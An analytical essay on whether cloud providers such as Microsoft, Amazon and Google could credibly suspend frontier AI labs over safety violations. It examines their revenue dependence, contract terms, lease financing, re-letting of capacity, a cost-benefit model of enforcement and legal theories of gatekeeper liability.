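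Anthropic is committed to its computing contracts, but its own customers can leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In 2025, customers who pay by usage brought in $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Reuters. During a suspension of a few weeks, many of them would move to another lab, and some would not come back. Anthropic might then struggle to pay for computing power it had ordered for the 2030s, so a short suspension could cost the provider much more than a few weeks' rent.

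### Backlog

Microsoft's backlog was $392 billion in September 2025 and $625 billion three months later, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI's $250 billion order for Azure services in October was the main reason for the increase. The Next Platform reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of the December figure, or about $281 billion. At the rate OpenAI was paying Microsoft in late 2026, OpenAI would take about seven years to spend that amount. The backlog rose to $678 billion in June 2026 and was $677 billion in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*.

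Google's backlog was $514 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady*. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports that Amazon's was $364 billion in the first quarter, when OpenAI increased its commitment to Amazon by $100 billion.

Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated how much of each cloud's revenue and backlog came from OpenAI and Anthropic together in the second quarter of 2026. The last two columns below show its estimates, as reported by Business Today. The revenue column shows the companies' own figures for the following quarter.

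| Cloud business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Two labs' share of revenue (Jefferies) | Two labs' share of backlog (Jefferies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure | $33.2 billion, up 48% in a year | about 25% | 30–40% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion, up 39% | about 6% | 45–50% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion, up 103% | about 45%, not counting office software | about 40% |

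These are one bank's estimates, and the 45% for Google looks high. Google Cloud's revenue that quarter was $24.8 billion, including office software. Even if only $15 billion of that came from outside office software, 45% of it would be about $6.8 billion. Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure averaged about $6.3 billion a quarter over the first nine months of 2026, based on the increase Mint reports, and Google was only one of its suppliers. The estimate is still possible, because OpenAI also rents from Google, and Google may be counting sales of chips or of Claude itself.

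Amazon has the biggest gap between the two labs' share of current revenue and their share of backlog. They provided about 6% of AWS's revenue but nearly half of its backlog. If Amazon had suspended both labs in the spring of 2026, it would have lost little revenue that quarter but put a large part of its expected growth at risk. Jefferies expected the labs' share of AWS revenue to reach 12% to 18% by the third quarter, so the immediate cost of a suspension is probably rising quickly.

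For Amazon too, the labs' share depends on whether it is measured against sales or operating profit. AWS made 23% of Amazon's sales in the third quarter but 63% of its operating profit. If the labs' share of AWS revenue did reach 12% to 18%, and their business was as profitable as the rest of AWS, they would have provided 3% to 4% of Amazon's sales and 8% to 11% of its operating profit.

The size of a backlog also depends on what counts as a commitment. The Decoder, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's commitment to Google at about $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of Google's backlog at the time. The minimum in Anthropic's later filing is $114.5 billion. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on chip capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, which may explain the difference. Whether a lab would have to pay these sums if its provider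 suspended it depends on the contracts.

A suspension of a few weeks would leave a contract in force, and the backlog would hardly change. If the provider ended the contract, it would have to remove the unearned part from the backlog in its next report. Subtracting Anthropic's $44.9 billion from Jefferies' range for Microsoft leaves between $160 billion and $225 billion for OpenAI, so ending OpenAI's contract could shrink Microsoft's backlog by a quarter to a third in one reporting period. Microsoft's executives would therefore find it much easier to pause OpenAI's service than to end it.

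### Oracle and CoreWeave

Some smaller providers rely on one or two customers far more heavily than Microsoft relies on OpenAI. Oracle, a database company that has moved into cloud computing, signed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle was about $2 trillion in the spring of 2026. Subtracting the other three companies' backlogs leaves roughly $550 billion for Oracle, so the OpenAI contract probably made up more than half of Oracle's backlog.

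CoreWeave does little besides rent out AI chips, so it has no other large business, such as office software or online retail, to make up for losing a major customer. Its largest customer provided 30% of its revenue in the quarter to September 2026, and the next largest provided 24%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). A year earlier, one customer had provided 67%. CoreWeave identifies large customers only by letters, and may reuse a letter for a different customer in a later report, so these figures don't show whether either of the two is a frontier lab. If CoreWeave cut off the larger one, it would lose about $1.1 billion in revenue a quarter.

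The providers that most need a lab's money are the least able to cut the lab off, which is a problem for any policy that relies on every provider to enforce the same rules. A lab that expected trouble over safety could move its riskiest work to one of these providers that had enough chips.

### How share prices put pressure on executives

A company's share price depends mostly on the future profits investors expect. Backlog is one of the best public clues to those profits, so bad news about a lab can lower its cloud provider's share price long before the provider loses any revenue.

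A fall in a cloud provider's share price can easily cost its shareholders more than the revenue at stake. Microsoft was worth about $4 trillion in late October 2026, so a 1% fall would cost its shareholders about $40 billion, roughly what OpenAI pays Microsoft in a year at the latest rate. Microsoft's executives would lose money too, because the company pays them partly in shares that they receive over three or four years.

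A low share price also makes data centres more expensive to build, at least for companies that sell shares to fund them. Alphabet spent more cash than it brought in during the third quarter of 2026. It borrowed $28.7 billion and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). If its share price halved, it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Executives at a company in this position have good reason not to suspend one of its biggest customers, because doing so would frighten investors.

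There is less direct evidence of how investors react to news about a lab. In the clearest case, reports in October 2026 that Anthropic's growth was slowing worsened a fall in technology shares, according to Hindustan Times, but investors were already worried that companies were spending too much on AI. Microsoft's shares fell in January 2026 after it reported that OpenAI made up 45% of its backlog. The same results also showed slightly disappointing cloud growth and very high spending on data centres, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was about OpenAI.

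After the results for the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's shares fell about 11% in after-hours trading because profits missed forecasts and spending had soared, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reports that Amazon's shares fell by more than 5%. Microsoft's rose 3%, although it was relying on OpenAI more than ever. These reactions show that investors are nervous about the cost of AI, but we can't use them to estimate how far a provider's shares would fall if it suspended a lab.

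Investors can also punish a provider for depending too much on a lab. The Decoder reports that Oracle's shares fell 45% in the months after it announced its OpenAI contract, though other worries about AI spending probably contributed. If investors dislike this kind of dependence, executives have a reason to find other customers. A provider with more customers could then enforce safety requirements with less risk to its revenue. Microsoft has been trying to rely less on OpenAI's models. The Next Web reports that the company has built its own models, offers its cloud customers more than 11,000 models and is investing $5 billion in Anthropic. Even so, about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026 probably came from OpenAI.

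## Contract terms and purpose-built capacity

Large computing contracts often include a take-or-pay commitment, in which the lab promises to pay for a minimum amount of service whether or not it uses that much. A provider could therefore enforce its rules by suspending service without losing this revenue, but only if the contract allows the suspension and the lab can pay its bills while its products are offline.

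### What Anthropic owes if it uses nothing

Anthropic raised two of its minimum spending commitments shortly before its listing. Its amended filing of 10 November 2026 put them at $121.3 billion for Google and at least $47.2 billion for Microsoft, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. Amazon's minimum is still $110 billion, and if Anthropic spends less, it must cover the difference with a "true-up" payment, according to Mint's *Explained*. The Google contract has a similar clause. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

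Averaged over each contract, the minimums come to about $1.4 billion a month for Google, $0.9 billion for Amazon and $0.6 billion for Microsoft. Actual payments will start lower and grow as the providers deliver more machines. If Amazon suspended Anthropic for two months, Anthropic might spend $2 billion less than planned, but the $110 billion minimum would stay the same, so Anthropic would have to make up the spending later or pay the difference.

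Providers expect to earn more than the minimum, though, and the guarantee doesn't cover the excess. Reports in the spring put Anthropic's total commitment to Google at about $200 billion, so the minimum may cover only 60% of what Google hopes to receive. If a suspension cut Anthropic's spending from $200 billion to $195 billion, Anthropic would still be far above the minimum and would owe Google nothing for the lost months.

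The guarantee also depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Kahn puts the revenue Anthropic had under contract from its own customers in June at about $10.8 billion, far less than the commitments due.

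Anthropic could probably keep paying through a short interruption. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and it has since raised more by selling shares. But if a suspension lasted many months, customers would leave, lenders might become nervous, and the provider could end up with a large claim against a company that couldn't pay it.

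### How the contracts can end

Some of Anthropic's contracts are much easier to leave than others. The table takes its terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which collected them from the October filing, and uses the November minimums for Google and Microsoft.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
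| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | May 2033 | Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161.2 billion | five years for each lease | Only on a default |
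| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Late delivery, poor availability or uncured material breach |

CNA quotes Microsoft's contract as "non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach", and Mint and Tom's Hardware describe the same exception for Amazon. A material breach is a failure serious enough to deprive the other side of much of what it was paying for. It is "uncured" if the party at fault doesn't fix it in the time allowed.

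These clauses make it risky for a provider to suspend service on weak grounds. A provider that cut off a lab without the right to do so would be withholding the main thing it had promised. If a court or arbitrator later judged the suspension wrongful, the lab could plausibly argue material breach, end the contract and stop owing the rest of its minimum. This is an inference from the reported wording, and a court might read the full contracts differently. If the inference is right, Amazon could lose its claim to roughly $100 billion by wrongly suspending Anthropic in early 2027.

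A short suspension would be safer for the provider, because it could presumably remedy a breach of contract by turning the machines back on. It would also help if the contract listed specific safety violations as grounds for suspension. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer who breaks their usage rules or creates a security risk, but a lab spending $100 billion can negotiate its own terms. Without a clear clause, the provider would have to prove, often with evidence from someone else, that the lab had broken a safety requirement and that the violation justified cutting it off.

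Microsoft may have a less dangerous option, which is to withhold the next batch of machines over a safety concern. Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, so Microsoft might lose only the revenue from that batch. This would limit Anthropic's growth without interrupting anything it already runs. It would be a poor response to a dangerous model already in use, though it would be reasonable if a lab kept missing deadlines for safety tests.

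Even if Anthropic gained the right to leave a contract, it wouldn't necessarily use it. In August 2026, Lambda, a smaller cloud provider, agreed to supply Anthropic with $34.9 billion of computing, and either side could end the deal if Lambda failed to lease a site by a set date. Lambda missed the date, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд*, but neither side gave notice and Anthropic said it had no plans to. When computing is scarce, a lab whose service is suspended wants it restored more than it wants to stop paying. If prices fell and Anthropic had ordered too much, it might welcome a wrongful suspension as grounds for ending the contract.

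### OpenAI and SpaceXAI

The cancellation terms of OpenAI's computing contracts remain mostly undisclosed because, as Tom's Hardware notes, the company has filed for a listing only confidentially. Under US accounting rules, a provider generally can't count future revenue in its backlog if the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Microsoft counts OpenAI's $250 billion Azure order in its backlog, so OpenAI probably can't cancel the order without such a penalty. But the backlog doesn't show whether Microsoft is allowed to suspend OpenAI over safety, or what Microsoft would lose if it did so wrongly.

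Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is unusual because either side can end it without proving that the other did anything wrong. According to SpaceX's listing documents, quoted in Willison (2026), the original contracts were worth $1.25 billion a month and either party could end them on 90 days' notice. Tom's Hardware reports that the deal has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The table notes the initial periods.

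Once those periods end, SpaceXAI could give notice over a safety problem with little risk of a wrongful termination claim. It would give up about $3.1 billion a month, with no minimum payment to offset the loss. However, 90 days' notice is far too long if a model is already doing harm. SpaceXAI also develops rival models, so it could use the clause to hurt a competitor and call it a safety measure. Anthropic can leave on the same terms, which weakens the threat of termination if Anthropic can find machines elsewhere.

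### Data centres built around one lab

A provider usually has to buy machines years before it collects most of the rent. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, including about $35 billion for chips, according to industry estimates reported in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025). Amazon has built a campus called Rainier specifically to train and run Anthropic's models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and had secured up to five gigawatts of new capacity.

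At $50 billion a gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost $250 billion, more than twice Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. The actual cost is probably lower, because Amazon designs its own chips and may not build all five gigawatts. Still, Amazon could collect the entire minimum without recovering what it spent, so it needs Anthropic to keep growing or another customer to use the machines.

In theory, sunk costs, meaning money a provider has already spent and can't get back, shouldn't affect whether it enforces a safety requirement. Suppose a lab pays $12 billion a year for a data centre, and the next-best customer would pay $9 billion. Replacing the lab would cost the provider $3 billion a year, whether the data centre cost $50 billion or $5 billion to build. If nobody else wanted the machines, the provider would lose $12 billion a year, minus whatever it saved on electricity.

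In practice, sunk costs can influence executives, who may not want to admit that a $50 billion project now has no customer. The chips also lose value while they sit idle, because newer ones keep coming out. If $35 billion of chips last five years, a one-month suspension wastes nearly $600 million of their value.

### Who lent the money

Borrowing gives more companies a reason to keep a lab running. UA.News reports that in October 2026, Blackstone and three banks agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs with Broadcom. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes an earlier debt deal of roughly $36 billion with a similar structure.

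If Anthropic stopped paying for the October equipment and the equipment sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom would pay the difference. For example, if the debt was $59 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay about $23 billion and the lenders would lose about $16 billion. If the equipment was worthless, Broadcom would pay about $43 billion, the maximum UA.News reports.

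A suspension could therefore hurt companies that had no part in the decision. If Google cut off its cloud service and Anthropic's revenue collapsed, Anthropic might default on its leases, leaving Broadcom, Google's chip partner, with a large bill. Anthropic can also cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. Conversion would dilute Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, so either company could reduce its own stake by suspending the lab.

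The leases also put some computing power outside cloud providers' control. CNA reports that Anthropic is moving from relying entirely on cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips it leases directly. It also reports that neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases except on a default. A chip lessor could normally repossess equipment if the customer stopped paying, but a missed safety test wouldn't obviously count as a default. The data centre's operator might still be able to cut the power, but that operator might be a property company that knows nothing about AI.

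National Law Review puts purchase commitments at $320 billion of the $895.4 billion Anthropic owed at the end of September. The remaining $575 billion or so is mostly leases. Accountants can treat a cloud contract for dedicated machines as a lease, so we can't conclude that Anthropic will control nearly two-thirds of its computing itself. But its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total only $278.5 billion, less than a third of what it owed. A policy that covered only those three contracts would miss much of the computing power Anthropic has arranged.

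### Finding another customer

Re-letting means finding a new customer for capacity that another customer has given up or lost. This would be easiest in a market like that of 2026, when Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing than it could supply. Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic runs short of computing, it rents extra machines for short periods, typically at a higher price per unit.

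SpaceX has shown how quickly a company can find new users for computing capacity at this scale. It was using its Colossus data centres for its own models, but in May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, which reports that SpaceX was renting out capacity because its own model development had faltered. Within about a month, SpaceX had found two customers who together agreed to pay more than $2 billion a month.

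This kind of capacity is relatively easy to re-let because it uses Nvidia's chips, which most AI developers already know how to program. TPUs and Trainium chips need different software, so fewer customers could start using them immediately. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs were riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips for this reason, according to UA.News. Google has some protection because it uses TPUs for its own models. It was short enough of computing power to rent some from SpaceX, so it could probably use any TPUs that Anthropic gave up. Amazon can use Trainium to serve other companies' models, but it would need a lot of demand to fill a million chips.

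Most customers big enough to take over a frontier lab's machines are other frontier labs. A provider can give the machines to another lab if only one has behaved badly, but that doesn't solve a problem that affects the whole industry, such as a new kind of model that several labs have built without adequate tests.

A provider that suspends a lab temporarily will also struggle to re-let its capacity. If the provider expects the lab to return in six weeks, it can't promise the machines to someone else for three years. It could offer short rentals, but few customers could set up work on thousands of unfamiliar chips in time. Re-letting therefore helps more when a provider ends a contract than when it pauses one, although a pause is the milder and legally safer sanction.

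The market may not stay this tight. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. It also says the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay, and promised revenue that never arrives. A provider that suspended a lab in such a market might not find another customer to replace it, and the lab would be keener to escape its contract. A wrongful suspension would therefore cost the provider more in a weak market, when it would also be less able to afford the loss.

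### Moving the work elsewhere

Copying a finished model to another provider is fairly easy. The cost and delay that Anthropic warned investors about probably come more from making the model run well on different chips. Engineers may have to rewrite the most heavily used parts of the code, then check that the model is fast enough and still gives the right results. Moving a large training run is harder because it needs thousands of chips working together in one place, and changing the type of chip partway through could introduce errors.

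Anthropic has already adapted its work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it wouldn't have to learn a new system from scratch if one provider cut it off. Finding enough machines would be a larger problem, because it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and competes for it with richer companies. It would also still owe the old provider its contractual minimum unless the suspension was wrongful, so it might pay two companies for the same work.

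But Anthropic might be able to keep its products running without finding new machines. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of its spending on computing, according to Tom's Hardware, while at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. If one provider supplied 40% of Anthropic's computing and suspended all of it, the remaining 60% would still be more than twice what Anthropic needed for paying customers. It could stop some research and use those machines to run Claude.

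The move would take time, and customers who bought Claude through the provider that suspended Anthropic might still lose access. But a suspension by one provider would probably slow Anthropic's research more than it disrupted the public. The sanction is therefore less drastic than it first appears, and possibly more useful if the concern is training new models. However, Anthropic would choose which projects to stop, so if a provider suspended it over a dangerous training run, Anthropic could move that run to another cloud and cancel a harmless project instead.

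OpenAI was less able to do this when it relied more on Microsoft. In one set of reported accounts, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, roughly the cost of serving its customers, went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. Some of that was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than rent for computers. Even so, Microsoft could very likely have taken most of ChatGPT offline. OpenAI's newer contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others will weaken that power as the new computers arrive.

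A lab has little chance of replacing a large provider within a few weeks, but over a few years it can sign new contracts or build its own data centres. A provider that suspends a lab even once may persuade that lab and others to do so.

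## When enforcement would pay, and when the threat is credible

A provider that suspends a lab loses money immediately. The suspension lowers the chance of an accident that might never have happened, and most of the benefit may go to other people. The model below combines these costs and benefits in one formula to show which matter most. It is only an illustration, and it assumes the provider cares only about money.

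### A simple model

Such a provider would enforce a safety requirement if:

p(sD + L) + F > sdV + M

The left side is what the provider gains by enforcing, and the right side is what it loses.

- **p** is how much enforcement reduces the probability of a serious accident. If a suspension cut the risk from 15% to 5%, p would be 10%.
- **s** is the provider's equity stake, as a fraction of the lab.
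- **D** is the amount of the lab's value that the accident would destroy.
- **L** is what the accident would cost the provider apart from its shares, such as damages it had to pay to victims.
- **F** is the penalty the provider can expect for failing to enforce: the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it.
- **V** is the lab's value today, and **d** is the fraction of it that enforcement would remove.
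- **M** is the business the provider would lose, after subtracting what it earns by re-letting the machines.

L matters only if the accident happens. F is outside the brackets because a regulator could fine a provider for ignoring a breach even if no accident followed.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest value of p that would make enforcement worthwhile:

p = (sdV + M − F) / (sD + L)

### Microsoft and OpenAI

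This example uses Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI and the $852 billion valuation that Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) reports for OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. For lost business, it uses one month of the $24.1 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI in its 2026 financial year, or about $2 billion. That is the most Microsoft could lose in an average month of that year, because the figure is revenue, not profit, and Microsoft might also rent some machines to other customers or still collect its contractual minimum.

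The other inputs are assumptions: a suspension would remove 5% of OpenAI's value, an accident would destroy half of it ($426 billion), and L and F are zero, which is roughly true under US federal law in late 2026.

Enforcement would then cost Microsoft $11.5 billion on its shares (0.27 × 0.05 × 852) and $2 billion in business, or about $13.5 billion in total. The accident would cost it $115 billion (0.27 × 426). Microsoft should enforce only if doing so reduced the probability of the accident by more than 13.5/115, or about 12 percentage points.

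That test is very hard to meet, because Microsoft would have to believe both that OpenAI had at least a 12% chance of an accident bad enough to halve its value and that a month's suspension would prevent it. If OpenAI didn't use the month to fix the problem, the suspension would only postpone the accident.

With more recent figures (a $1.25 trillion valuation, a 24% stake and $3.3 billion of lost business), the threshold is still about 12%, because a higher valuation raises the cost of both a suspension and an accident. OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new funding round at that valuation in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the valuation on television.

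The assumption about d matters far more. The threshold would be about 4% if a suspension removed only 1% of OpenAI's value, and 42% if it removed 20%. We have little evidence about which is closer to the truth, so the 12% is a rough guide at best.

The next table uses the original inputs but varies the lost business and the expected penalty. A loss of zero could mean the contractual minimum covers everything. A loss of $10 billion equals three months of OpenAI's payments at the late-2026 rate, and $40 billion equals a year.

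| Business lost (M) | Threshold with no penalty | Expected penalty (F) of $5 billion | Expected penalty of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| $2 billion | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| $10 billion | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| $40 billion | 45% | 40% | 36% |

Each billion dollars of expected penalty offsets a billion dollars of lost business. An expected penalty of $13.5 billion would make a one-month suspension worthwhile even if the suspension did nothing to prevent an accident. The fine itself would have to be larger, because regulators might not be able to prove the provider's failure to act. If they had a 50% chance of proving it, the fine would have to be $27 billion.

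The calculation so far leaves out harm to the public. Suppose the accident would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people. If Microsoft had to pay for all of it, L would be 1,000 and the threshold would fall to about 1.2%. A suspension that cut the risk by 5 percentage points would then make money for Microsoft, whereas it would lose money under the earlier assumptions, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

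### What a bigger stake does

When only the provider's shares matter, the size of its stake cancels out of the formula, because a larger stake raises its losses from a suspension and from an accident in the same proportion. The threshold is then dV/D, or 10% in this example, so an investor with 1% of OpenAI would make the same decision as one with 50%.

A provider with no shares has a different threshold, (M − F)/L, because it only has to compare its lost business with the penalties and damages it might face. For a provider with both kinds of interest, the threshold is a weighted average of the two figures, and a larger stake pulls it towards dV/D. A larger stake therefore raises the threshold only if:

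dV·L > D(M − F)

The following table shows the effect when M is $2 billion, F is zero and the other inputs stay as they were.

| Provider's stake | Threshold if the accident costs the provider nothing beyond its shares | If it costs another $20 billion | If it costs another $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never worth enforcing | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| 27% | 12% | 10% | 6% |
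| 50% | 11% | 10% | 7% |

A provider with no shares and no liability would have nothing to gain by suspending a customer. A 27% stake would make it willing to act against a large enough danger, because the equity partly offsets its dependence on the lab's revenue. But if the provider would have to pay $100 billion after an accident, the same stake raises its threshold for acting from 2% to 6%.

US providers seem to face little liability for a lab's accidents, so they are probably closer to the left-hand column. Making Microsoft sell its OpenAI shares without changing anything else might leave it with even less reason to enforce. If a law created large enough penalties, the stake would instead reduce Microsoft's reason to enforce. With an expected penalty of $5 billion and $2 billion of lost business, a provider without shares would always enforce, while Microsoft would enforce only if p were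 above 7%.

In the model, the provider estimates the danger honestly, an assumption that favours equity stakes. In practice, a provider that owns a quarter of a lab may be too ready to believe that the lab's new AI model is safe.

### What makes a gatekeeper reliable

The best-known theory of gatekeepers comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman asks when the law should hold someone liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly benefited from, but could have disrupted by refusing to cooperate. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists his four conditions, which are roughly:

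- The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties can't deter the wrongdoer directly.
- Private companies don't already have enough reason to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could buy from.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

For the worst accidents, frontier AI meets the condition that penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough. A lab worth $852 billion couldn't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not fully deter it. For a missed report or a late safety test, fining the lab would probably be enough. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is hard to establish.

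The gap between 12% and 1.2% in the worked example suggests that providers' own incentives are too weak, which is Kraakman's reason for legal intervention. But the same gap makes it doubtful that providers "will" stop misconduct, even though they can. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* points out that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, but a cloud provider that collects rent, resale fees and gains on its shares in a lab benefits when that lab cuts corners to release a model sooner.

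Detecting misconduct is also a problem. Zittrain describes Kraakman's three roles. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches over a client it knows well. Cloud providers could easily act as bouncers, for example by refusing a large training run to a lab without a permit. They would have to act as chaperones to judge whether the lab tested its model properly. The technical information that Microsoft and Amazon can get through their partnerships would help, but those partnerships also give them the strongest reasons to be lenient.

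Badly designed liability can discourage a gatekeeper from monitoring. In 1991 a US court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a passive distributor and cleared it of responsibility for an allegedly defamatory newsletter. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened what its users posted. Zittrain notes that the court recognised Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the decision the next year. If the law punished a cloud provider only for breaches it knew about, the provider could likewise limit its liability by monitoring its customers as little as possible.

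### When the time comes to carry out the threat

A provider may sincerely intend to suspend any lab that skips a safety test, then change its mind when a lab skips one. Suppose OpenAI released a model without a required test, and the model turned out to be harmless. Suspending OpenAI afterwards would prevent no accident, so p would be zero. Microsoft would lose $13.5 billion only to deter later violations, and OpenAI could guess that Microsoft wouldn't go through with the suspension.

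Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) describes a similar problem inside companies. If the law makes a firm pay for everything its employees do wrong, the firm may threaten to investigate misconduct but have no reason to follow through, because an investigation costs money and may produce evidence against the firm. Employees realise this and ignore the threat. Kraakman proposes making part of the firm's liability depend on whether it took reasonable steps. In the model, such a rule would raise F, the only term that can make enforcement worthwhile when p is zero.

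Economists have studied the same kind of weakness in lending. A "soft budget constraint" is a spending limit that a funder doesn't enforce. János Kornai used the term for socialist economies, where firms knew that the state would cover their losses. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that a bank interested only in profit can have the same problem.

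In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank to fund a project. A good project takes one period and a poor one takes two. The entrepreneur knows which kind it is, but the bank finds out only after lending the first instalment. Suppose each period costs $10 billion and a finished poor project returns $14 billion. The bank would not have agreed at the start to spend $20 billion to get $14 billion. But once it has spent the first $10 billion, it can spend another $10 billion and get $14 billion back, which is better than stopping with nothing. An entrepreneur with a poor project expects this and so applies for the money anyway.

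The bank could promise in advance to stop lending, but Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the bank and the borrower can renegotiate any such promise, and both would want to. A cloud contract with an automatic suspension clause has the same weakness if the provider and the lab can agree to waive it. The clause would be more credible if a regulator or another outside party had to approve the waiver.

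Money a provider has already spent affects its decision in a similar way. Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion to build and will earn $60 billion in rent, after running costs. Before construction, turning the lab away would cost the provider $10 billion in expected profit. After construction, losing the lab would cost it $60 billion, minus whatever it could earn from other customers. A provider will therefore find it much easier to insist on safety conditions before it builds than to enforce them afterwards.

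Dewatripont and Maskin find that having more lenders can make the threat credible. If the first bank has only enough money for one instalment, it must persuade a second bank to pay for the rest in exchange for part of the return. The first bank then keeps less of the benefit from monitoring the project, so it monitors less and the finished project is worth less. Nobody will spend $10 billion to finish a project that would return only $9 billion, so entrepreneurs with poor projects don't apply. But good projects that take a long time may also lose their funding.

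Having several cloud providers doesn't necessarily make a lab easier to discipline. The second bank helps because the project can't continue without it, but a second cloud provider may replace the first. Also, the mechanism works by making the first bank monitor less, which a safety regulator would not want a cloud provider to do.

However, a threat can work even if the lab isn't sure it will be carried out. Suppose OpenAI would gain $10 billion by skipping a test, and a suspension would reduce its value by $42.6 billion. OpenAI should comply if it thinks Microsoft is more than 23% likely to enforce. Outsiders can calculate much of Microsoft's cost from public accounts, but they don't know how dangerous Microsoft thinks a model is or how much it worries about its reputation. That uncertainty might be enough to persuade a cautious lab to comply, in which case Microsoft avoids the cost of a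 suspension.

### Enforcing alone

OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. If one of them suspended OpenAI, the others could offer to take over the work. Kraakman argues that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoers depends largely on how easily they can find someone else to deal with.

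Suppose a suspension by all five providers would cut the probability of an accident by 15 percentage points, but one by Microsoft alone would cut it by only 3, because OpenAI would move the risky work elsewhere. In the worked example, joint action would save Microsoft an expected $17.3 billion on its shares, more than the $13.5 billion it would cost. Acting alone would save only $3.5 billion. A suspension that OpenAI could partly avoid might do less damage to OpenAI's value, but even if d fell to 1%, it would cost Microsoft $4.3 billion, which is still more than it would save. Microsoft would therefore join a group suspension but wouldn't start one.

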